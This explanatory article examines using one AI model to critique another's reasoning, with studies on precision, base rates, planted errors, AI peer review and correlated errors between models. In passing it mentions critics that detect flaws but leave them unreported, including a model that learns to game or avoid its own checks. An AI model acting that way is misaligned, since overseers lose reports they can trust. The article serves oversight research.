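# Using one AI model to criticise another's reasoning, and how the criticism degrades

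## How one model criticises another's reasoning

In cross-model critique, one AI model looks for flaws in a different model's work, such as an argument, a mathematical proof, a computer program or a research paper. People use it because language models now produce such work faster than anyone can read it carefully, and because a model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones.

Terms vary between papers. Here, the author is the model whose work is being examined, which papers also call the solver, the generator or the examinee. The critic is the model asked to find flaws in that work. An objection is one specific claim by the critic that something in the work is wrong or missing. The judge reads the work and any critique, then decides whether the work is correct. The judge is often a person and sometimes a third model. A round is one further turn of critique, or of critique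 and reply, on the same piece of work. Self-critique is when one model is both author and critic.

### Four acts that go by the name of critique

Suppose someone asks a model when a cyclist will get home. She leaves at noon, rides 30 km to a town at 30 km/h, turns round at once and rides back into the wind at 10 km/h. The author replies with a five-step argument:

1. The ride out is 30 km at 30 km/h, so it takes 1 hour.
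2. The ride back is 30 km at 10 km/h, so it takes 3 hours.
3. The average speed over the whole trip is halfway between 30 and 10, which is 20 km/h.
4. The whole trip is 60 km.
5. At 20 km/h, 60 km takes 3 hours, so she is home at 3 pm.

Step 3 is false. She spends three times as long at the lower speed, so her average is 60 km over 4 hours, or 15 km/h, and she gets home at 4 pm. Step 5 follows correctly from the steps before it, but it is wrong because it relies on step 3.

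A critic could respond with the verdict "incorrect". That is true, and it is enough for a judge who only wants to discard bad answers. But the judge cannot check the verdict without redoing the problem.

Stating an objection gives the judge a specific claim to check. The critic writes that step 3 takes the midpoint of two speeds, although the cyclist rides for 1 hour at one and 3 hours at the other. Anyone can confirm this in a few seconds, and could also see that the critic was wrong if it had objected to step 4 instead.

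A critic can also expose an inconsistency by asking a question, such as "How long do the two rides take together?" The author adds up its first two steps and answers 4 hours, which contradicts the 3 hours in step 5. The question doesn't identify which step is wrong, so someone still has to work that out.

The critic can also rewrite the work and return a new argument whose answer is 4 pm. This may give the reader a better answer, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the old one. The rewrite can also introduce new errors, which a critic would then have to find.

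In the early OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on most of these acts as separate tasks. The tasks included answering yes or no to whether an answer contains flaws, writing a critique of it, improving the answer with or without a critique, and judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful. In one example, a model's summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary names the game, Minecraft. Because the tasks are separate, researchers can test whether a model that correctly classifies an answer as flawed can also name the flaw.

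Commercial products often combine criticism with revision. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a report-writing tool in which a GPT model drafts a report and a Claude model checks and improves it before delivery. Microsoft calls the feature Critique, though the user receives an improved report rather than a list of objections.

### Cross-examination in *LM vs LM*

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) built a method that consists almost entirely of questions. They took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to lead a witness into contradicting an earlier statement. They hypothesised that a model that has made a false claim will probably also make other claims inconsistent with it.

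The procedure has three stages. In the setup, the researchers show the critic a factual claim by the author and ask for questions about it, which the author then answers one at a time. In the follow-up stage, the critic reads the answers, states whether it has more questions and, if so, writes them. This repeats until the critic has no more questions or the exchange reaches five turns. Finally, the critic must declare the claim "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers count the claim as rejected if the critic produces neither word, which happened in roughly 9 to 15 percent of examinations.

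In the paper's opening example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The critic asks it who the Greek god of marriage is, and the model now answers Hymenaeus. Further questions establish that Hera is the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up about Hymenaeus, the critic declares the original claim incorrect. It bases this verdict on the first model's other answers, without consulting a reference book.

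Cross-examination worked well for its time. Cohen and colleagues tested it on four sets of factual questions. GPT-3 was both author and critic, and a majority vote over three examinations decided each claim. The critic caught between 71 and 78 percent of the false claims, whereas asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18 to 23 percent. About four in five of the claims that the critic rejected were false. Cohen and colleagues attribute much of this success to the follow-up questions, because the catch rate fell by six or seven points without them. But some of the gain may come from the vote, since voting without follow-ups did about as well as a single examination with them.

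Two of the three pairings in the experiment used the same model on both sides, despite the title. In the third, ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta.

The method can detect only contradictions, so it misses a false claim when the author's other answers are consistent with it. In about 80 percent of the cases the researchers inspected where the critic had accepted a false claim, the author had also given wrong answers along the way. One author claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the critic asked again, the author repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. An octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each, but the author's answers were consistent because they described a cube. A critic that used its own knowledge of solids could object at once.

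### Why critique should work, and what would make it fail

The argument for relying on critique has four premises:

1. Finding a flaw is easier than avoiding it.
2. The critic states the flaws that it finds.
3. A reader can check a pointed objection more easily than the whole work.
4. The author and the critic do not make the same mistakes together.

If finding flaws were no easier than avoiding them, it would be hard to explain why a model makes mistakes that it can then spot. Saunders and colleagues raise this puzzle and answer it with a comparison to complexity theory, where a solution can be easy to check but hard to find. A simpler reason is that whoever writes a five-step argument must get every step right, while the critic needs to find only one that is wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change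 to a program often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks.

Criticism is harder when nobody can say exactly what a correct answer would be. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that checking a program used to be easier than writing one, but that for coding agents this is reversing. Producing a complex program has become easy, and checking it reliably is now harder. Tests and scoring rubrics only approximate what users want, and users often can't specify a requirement until they see a program that doesn't meet it. This conflicts less with the OpenAI team's view than it first appears, because one bug is enough to refute a program, whereas the Qwen Team are concerned with establishing that it does everything its user intended. Criticism depends mainly on the easier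 task of finding a bug, but it also involves the harder task when the flaw is something the author left out.

A critic may also detect a flaw and fail to report it. A model might correctly label the cyclist's argument "incorrect" and then, when a judge asks for the reason, object to step 4 instead of the real flaw. Saunders and colleagues worry about this because a model that can tell an answer is bad but can't explain why is not much help to a person. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately tuned OpenAI's code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy tool. They also watch for a model that leaves flaws unreported because it has learned to game or avoid its own checks.

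One of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used illustrates the claim that objections are easy to check. The author receives a logic puzzle with many short conditions and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A critique names one condition that the solution breaks, so the judge can check that condition and ignore the rest.

Research mathematics is messier, but it can work in much the same way. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed that all five were real. He could do so because he is a mathematician working in his own areas. One flag was that a proof in a paper he had co-written misdescribed the kernels of certain transformations, which most people could not check. When an objection takes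 as much expertise to assess as the original work, the judge gains much less from it, and a judge who finds false objections persuasive may end up worse off than with no critic. True objections carry a risk too, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

The author and critic may also make the same mistake. Taking the midpoint of two speeds is a common slip, and a critic that learned from much the same text as the author may miss the error in step 3. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn from feedback in words, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the author's blind spots. If the mistake comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model cannot fill it by critiquing itself. The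 obvious remedy is a critic from another developer, although two developers may well train on overlapping data.

A judge will have trouble telling most of these failures apart, because a critic may raise no objection whether it could not find the flaw, found it but did not report it, or shares the author's error.

### Critique in use in late 2026

Critique has become routine in code review. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits that need approval before they join the main program. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a system in which several agents running its model Claude examine each request, and Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, describes the steps. The agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each candidate finding against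 how the code actually behaves and drops the false ones. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each as a comment on the relevant line. It labels them "Important", "Nit" for minor matters or "Pre-existing" for bugs that were there before the change. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The system never approves or blocks a change, and a person still makes that decision.

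Anthropic runs this system on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that receive substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. In one case the agents flagged a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. The 1 percent figure counts only the incorrect findings that somebody noticed and marked, and it does not measure how many bugs the agents missed.

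When Claude also wrote the code, Anthropic's arrangement is close to self-critique. GitHub deliberately uses a different model family for Rubber Duck, a critic inside its command-line coding assistant. If a Claude model writes the code, a GPT model reviews it, and since May 2026 GitHub (2026) has also offered the reverse pairing. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic states each issue, its impact and a suggested change. It can read the code but cannot edit it. The model that wrote the code decides what to do with the feedback, so it judges objections to its own work, at least until a person looks at the result. In one of GitHub's examples, the critic found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently dropped three of the four search categories from every query.

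In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports that many fellow mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. In his chart of counterexamples found in preprints, about 6 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 had major errors, compared with 1.5 percent of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure amounts to two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If similar models both checked the drafts and counted the errors, the rate could also have dropped because authors removed only the errors that such models can find.

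These uses all bear on what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check alone. In a talk on *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes the aim as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Critique is one of the simpler proposals, and debate extends it by having two models argue against each other before a judge. Whether anyone practises scalable oversight yet depends on what counts. Trębacz presents OpenAI's code review as an example, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The AI code reviewers now in use mostly help people who could check the work themselves if they had the time, which is easier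 than helping a judge who could not check it however long they had.

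## What makes an objection good and how that is measured

A good objection identifies a real flaw in the work, is specific enough for a judge to check, matters to the conclusion, and raises a point nobody has already made.

In the cyclist's argument, the objection that step 3 takes the midpoint of two speeds passes all four. A critic could also have written any of these:

- "Step 4 is wrong, because the trip is only 30 km." This is a false objection, since she rides 30 km each way.
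- "The treatment of speed lacks rigour." This is a vague complaint. The critic may have noticed step 3, but the judge would have to redo the problem to find out.
- "Step 5 doesn't mention that she left at noon." This is a nitpick. It is true, but fixing it would leave the wrong answer in place.
- "Step 5 relies on a speed that is too high." This is a fair point, but it adds nothing once the critic has objected to step 3.

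In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists applied similar tests to 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on correctness 86 percent of the time, on evidence 88 percent and on significance only 60 percent. Some of that difference comes from significance having three options instead of two, but experts also seem to find it harder to agree on how much a flaw matters than on whether it exists.

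### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are true. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic finds. If a paper has ten flaws and a critic makes eight objections, six of which correctly name different flaws, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Recall is usually harder to measure because it requires knowing all the flaws, including any that every reader missed. When a critic only accepts or rejects answers, each rejection counts as an objection, so precision is the share of rejected answers that are flawed. Someone who uses such a critic to pick good answers may care more about the share of accepted answers that are correct, a different figure that is also called precision.

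The share of a critic's flags that are right also depends on what proportion of the arguments it reads are flawed. A critic might flag 70 percent of flawed arguments and 30 percent of sound ones. If half of 1,000 arguments are flawed, it flags 350 of the 500 flawed ones and 150 of the 500 sound ones, so 70 percent of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are flawed, it flags 70 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so 70 of its 340 flags, or about 21 percent, are right.

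In general, if *p* is the share of arguments that are flawed, *r* the share of flawed arguments that the critic flags, and *f* the share of sound arguments that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The critic tells good arguments from bad equally well in both cases, but a much larger share of its flags are wrong in the second. For 70 percent of its flags to be right again, it would have to flag only about 3 percent of sound arguments. In some uses, fewer than 10 percent of arguments are flawed. About 6 percent of the mathematics preprints from before August 2026 in Gehrunger's chart had major errors, and at that rate only 13 percent of this critic's flags would be right. The same arithmetic applies when an author fixes its mistakes and sends the work back for another round of criticism.

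The arguments that the critic accepts are more reliable when the work it reviews is better. In the first batch, 70 percent of the accepted arguments are sound. In the second, about 95 percent are, although 90 percent of all the arguments in that batch were sound before the critic read them.

### Early experiments at OpenAI

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Paid labellers listed every flaw they could find, and those who also saw up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though, and a longer list is weak evidence that the critiques help if people accept whatever the model suggests.

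The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record what it was. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without it. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71 percent of the assisted labellers' objections valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted labellers' objections. Recall was therefore a good deal higher with the model's help, while precision was almost the same. The assisted labellers filtered the model's critiques by choosing which ones to use.

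The same paper measures the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. A model writes two answers to a question. The researchers pick one using the model's yes-or-no estimate of whether each answer is flawed. Separately, they have the model criticise both answers and pick the one with the less severe valid criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

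The first method picked better answers on summaries and logic puzzles, and the gap on summaries was no smaller for larger models. The critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. OpenAI concludes in its summary of the research that the models know about some problems that they can't or don't put into words. That is one possible explanation, but Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might instead recognise the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries, without having noticed any particular flaw.

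Two years later, OpenAI used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code built from GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them, scoring whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

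CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. It also reported far more nonexistent bugs and nitpicks than they did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. They could adjust this trade-off by changing how strongly their selection method favoured longer critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false or trivial points.

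A further experiment shows the base-rate problem in practice. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6 percent a similarly low rating. CriticGPT was therefore useful for deciding which answers to recheck, even though contractors found no serious problem in about three in four of the answers it flagged. In some of the 24 percent, the critique may also have led the contractor to accept a problem that wasn't there.

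### Planting errors in research papers

Researchers can measure a critic's recall by planting errors in a paper and counting how many it finds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so he made some of the later errors by deleting information. He then ran the papers through models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and through two commercial reviewing tools. Another model matched their comments to the planted errors, and he checked a few of the matches himself.

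The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors that none caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the pre-registration details (a public record of the study's plan, made in advance) and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer would have asked about these, because without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the one that worked.

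Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch 71 errors. Some of the other comments may describe real problems that were in the papers before he altered them, and some are probably false or trivial, but nobody has sorted them. In general, the systems that caught more errors also made more comments. The combined score of 93 required more than 3,600 comments, including duplicates, or about 360 per paper. An author who had to read them all might reasonably prefer the critic that caught 60 errors.

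*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) covers part of this gap. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and had twelve AI systems review the altered papers and an unaltered copy of each. The errors came in four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems) and three levels of severity. One of the systems, Skepthical, is the team's own. It runs code to check numbers, uses computer algebra to check mathematics, and reads the cited papers.

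Skepthical caught 71 percent of the astrophysics errors and 77 percent of the machine-learning errors. GPT-5.5 alone, with very long instructions, caught 61 and 81 percent. The instructions made a large difference to weaker critics. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 percent. The long instructions raised Gemini's score to 37 percent, so a critic that finds few errors may just have had a poor prompt.

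Systems with access to tools didn't always use them. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47 percent of the false citations, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. Skepthical is designed to always fetch the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could also have fetched them, but it never did.

On the unaltered copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues define this rate as the share of a system's flags that are clearly false, whereas *f* in the formula above is the share of sound work that a critic flags. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of general objections. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which may partly explain Skepthical's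 low false-positive rate.

These rates look much better than the base-rate example would suggest, mainly because minor flaws count. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three were clearly false. Almost any paper has small flaws, so a critic that reports them can nearly always find a real one. The planted errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. If only flaws that undermine the conclusion counted, the base rate would be far lower, and precision probably would be too.

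### Naming a flaw without giving it enough weight

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise that a flaw matters. They took experiment designs from well-regarded machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2 percent of the text. A model reads both versions and chooses the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scores only if it chooses the original both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

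Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 78 percent on the 1,858 pairs, and its older Opus 4.6 scored 43 percent. The pairs are hard because the researchers removed those that were easy for several models. Some pairs may also have no right answer. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training check a sample, and they estimate that 86 percent of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

Many of Opus 4.6's mistakes depended on the order of the designs. It often chose correctly when it read the original first and wrongly when it read the original second. When it was right in only one order, it identified the planted flaw in 92 percent of its explanations for the correct choice, so those choices were rarely lucky guesses.

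The models' explanations suggest why they chose flawed designs. One model noticed that a design leaked information it shouldn't have, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Others assumed a design was sound because it followed common practice, or repeated the flawed design's own justification. Telling a model that one of the designs contained a flaw improved its score, and telling it what kind of flaw to look for helped more.

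A critic usually has only one version to judge. When the researchers had models score each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 69 percent of a sample of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Saunders and colleagues had worried about models that notice flaws but don't state them. The models in this test often stated the flaw but treated it as unimportant, so a judge who relies on the critic's overall verdict would not learn that the objection was decisive.

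### Comparing AI reviewers with human ones

Researchers can also measure a critic by comparing it with human experts on real papers, which contain no planted errors. The results of the two largest recent comparisons seem to conflict.

Kim and colleagues compared the published human reviews of 82 papers with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Scientists judged 92 percent of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer correct, and between 82 and 86 percent of those by the AI reviewers. But they rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant. They found 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, highly significant and well evidenced, compared with 48 percent of the best human reviewer's. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues think the limit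 held the models to a stricter standard, but it could also have helped the models, since a reviewer limited to five points has a reason to leave out trivial ones.

Even so, the scientists' most common complaints were that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field treats as normal and were too harsh about minor or irrelevant matters. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert called it irrelevant because such collaborations keep this material internally. Other objections were false. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in its data, although the paper described a procedure for correcting it.

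The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. This matters for anyone who plans to use a panel of several models. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer overlapped only slightly more than two human reviewers did.

The team then built an automatic benchmark from the ratings. A criticism counts towards precision only if it is correct, significant and well evidenced. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes.

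| AI reviewer | Most criticisms allowed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 53% | 38% |

GPT-5.4 found more flaws when it could make more criticisms, and its precision did not fall. So the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues found with CriticGPT is not inevitable, at least for a cautious critic that had been omitting good objections. However, the recall figures don't count real flaws that the critic found but the human reviewers missed.

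King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached a stronger conclusion in October. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve their drafts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88 percent had rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better, overall and in areas such as methods and framing. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the area.

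GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews in the main overall comparison, so it could have favoured one that merely sounded thorough. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs when GPT-5.5 could also read the paper being reviewed. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and also mostly preferred the AI reviews.

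The two studies conflict most directly on how often AI reviews are wrong. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. The newer model may explain some of this difference, and so may the method of checking. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, which should expose an objection like the one about air pollution. It would not expose the problem with the CERN objection, because the details really are missing and only someone who knows the field would see that they don't matter.

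Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the methodology behind the October result flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, but thinks that deciding what to publish still takes an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. The Harvard service had told its reviewers to concentrate on helping the author rather than on whether the paper met a journal's standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

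## Whether a different model is a more independent critic

A different model helps as a critic only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the author's. A critic with a good record on planted errors can still tend to miss the mistakes a particular author makes.

### What independence means

Two models err independently if knowing which questions one gets wrong doesn't help predict which the other gets wrong. Suppose each gets 20 percent of questions wrong. Both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions if they err independently, but on 20 percent if their errors coincide completely, in which case neither can correct the other. Most real pairs fall in between, and researchers call their errors correlated.

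For critique, the important measure is how often the critic accepts the author's wrong answers. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* reports a test in which three models solved 15 competition problems and checked one another's solutions. Of the 11 errors, eight came from answers that hit a length limit. In two others, models working separately had reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. A critic that shares the author's invalid step can't be expected to flag it, though two cases are too few to give a rate.

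Models from different companies may not be independent critics. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two of the models, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of those. The researchers know of no public statement that the two models are related.

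Changing a critic's prompt or persona doesn't change the underlying model. Telling it to act as a hostile referee may make it search more thoroughly for errors, and longer instructions did help some of the weaker models that reviewed astrophysics papers. But if the model has wrongly learned that an octahedron has eight vertices, a harsher persona won't correct that error.

Agreement between critics doesn't prove dependence, because two good critics agree whenever both are right. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to score their test of AI reviewers. When the models had a record of the planted error and only had to decide whether a review had caught it, their votes correlated at about 0.9. When they had to decide, without such a record, whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was valid, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The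 higher correlation probably reflects an easier task. Researchers who want to measure independence therefore look at whether models agree when they are wrong.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a critic helps depending on whose work it checks. Their critics only accept or reject answers. One way to use such a critic is to have the author keep trying until the critic accepts something. The more often the accepted answer is right, compared with the author's first attempt, the more the critic is worth. Lu and colleagues call this difference verifier gain:

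gain = precision − author's accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose an author is right 60 percent of the time, and a critic accepts 90 percent of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, and the critic accepts 540 of them. If it also accepts 30 percent of the 400 wrong answers, that adds 120, so 540 of the 660 accepted answers are right. That is 82 percent, a gain of 22 percentage points over the author's 60 percent. If the critic instead accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers, that adds 280, so 540 of 820 are right, or 66 percent, and the gain is 6 points. Accepting more wrong answers removes almost three-quarters of the gain, even though the critic still accepts 90 percent of correct ones.

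In general, if *a* is the author's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the critic accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*) − *a* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *w*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

The gain is zero when the critic accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it can never exceed the author's error rate, 1 − *a*. The more obvious measure, the share of correct verdicts, can be badly misleading. If an author is right 90 percent of the time, a critic that accepts every answer gives the correct verdict 90 percent of the time, but its gain is zero.

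The measure assumes unlimited retries and an author that sometimes gets the problem right. If the author always gets a problem wrong, each retry just gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on 144 pairings of author and critic, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

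### Checking one's own work, a relative's and a stranger's

The study covered 37 openly available models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, and questions on science and everyday knowledge. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The prompt described the critic as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, without identifying the model that wrote it.

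Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or models from their own family had written, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

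This was clearest in the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, where self-checking gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while producing it. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They also compared Qwen models before and after training to reason through problems. After this training, the models solved more problems and were better at criticising unrelated models, but accepted more of their own wrong answers.

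Critics also gained more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on recalling facts. A Sudoku solution is much quicker to check than to find, whereas checking a fact about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it.

Lu and colleagues may understate the benefit of a truly unrelated critic, because some of the models they treat as unrelated are fairly closely related. They count a model's original version and its further-trained version as separate families, and their DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. The study also scores only verdicts, so a critic that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full credit, even though its objection would mislead a judge.

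### Measuring how alike two models are

Since family labels are crude, Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared two models' lists for the same problems. The more similar the models' solutions were, the more of the author's wrong answers the critic accepted. This held both within and between families, and between families the gain also fell as similarity rose. The similarity score also reflects style and wording, so two models might look alike because they both write long solutions.

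Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare answers instead. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions and err independently, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. If they choose at random among the three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 64 + 1.3, or 65.3 percent. If the models give the same answer on 80 percent of questions, CAPA is (0.80 - 0.653) / (1 - 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each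 model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared answer from a near-guess.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged correct 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

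A judge can favour a related model without recognising its style, because it will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as right.

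More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. In their set of 71 models, the average was about 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. Sharing a developer added about two percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted figure rose to about 74 percent. In a separate set of 349 models, however, sharing both a developer and an underlying architecture added about 14 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about five. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as accuracy increases.

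Faulty answer keys might explain some of this, since models that give the right answer will all appear to make the same mistake. Better models also no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are more likely to be on the same hard questions.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that hard questions account for most of the overlap in models' errors. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After he adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. When he grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups matched the developers hardly better than chance.

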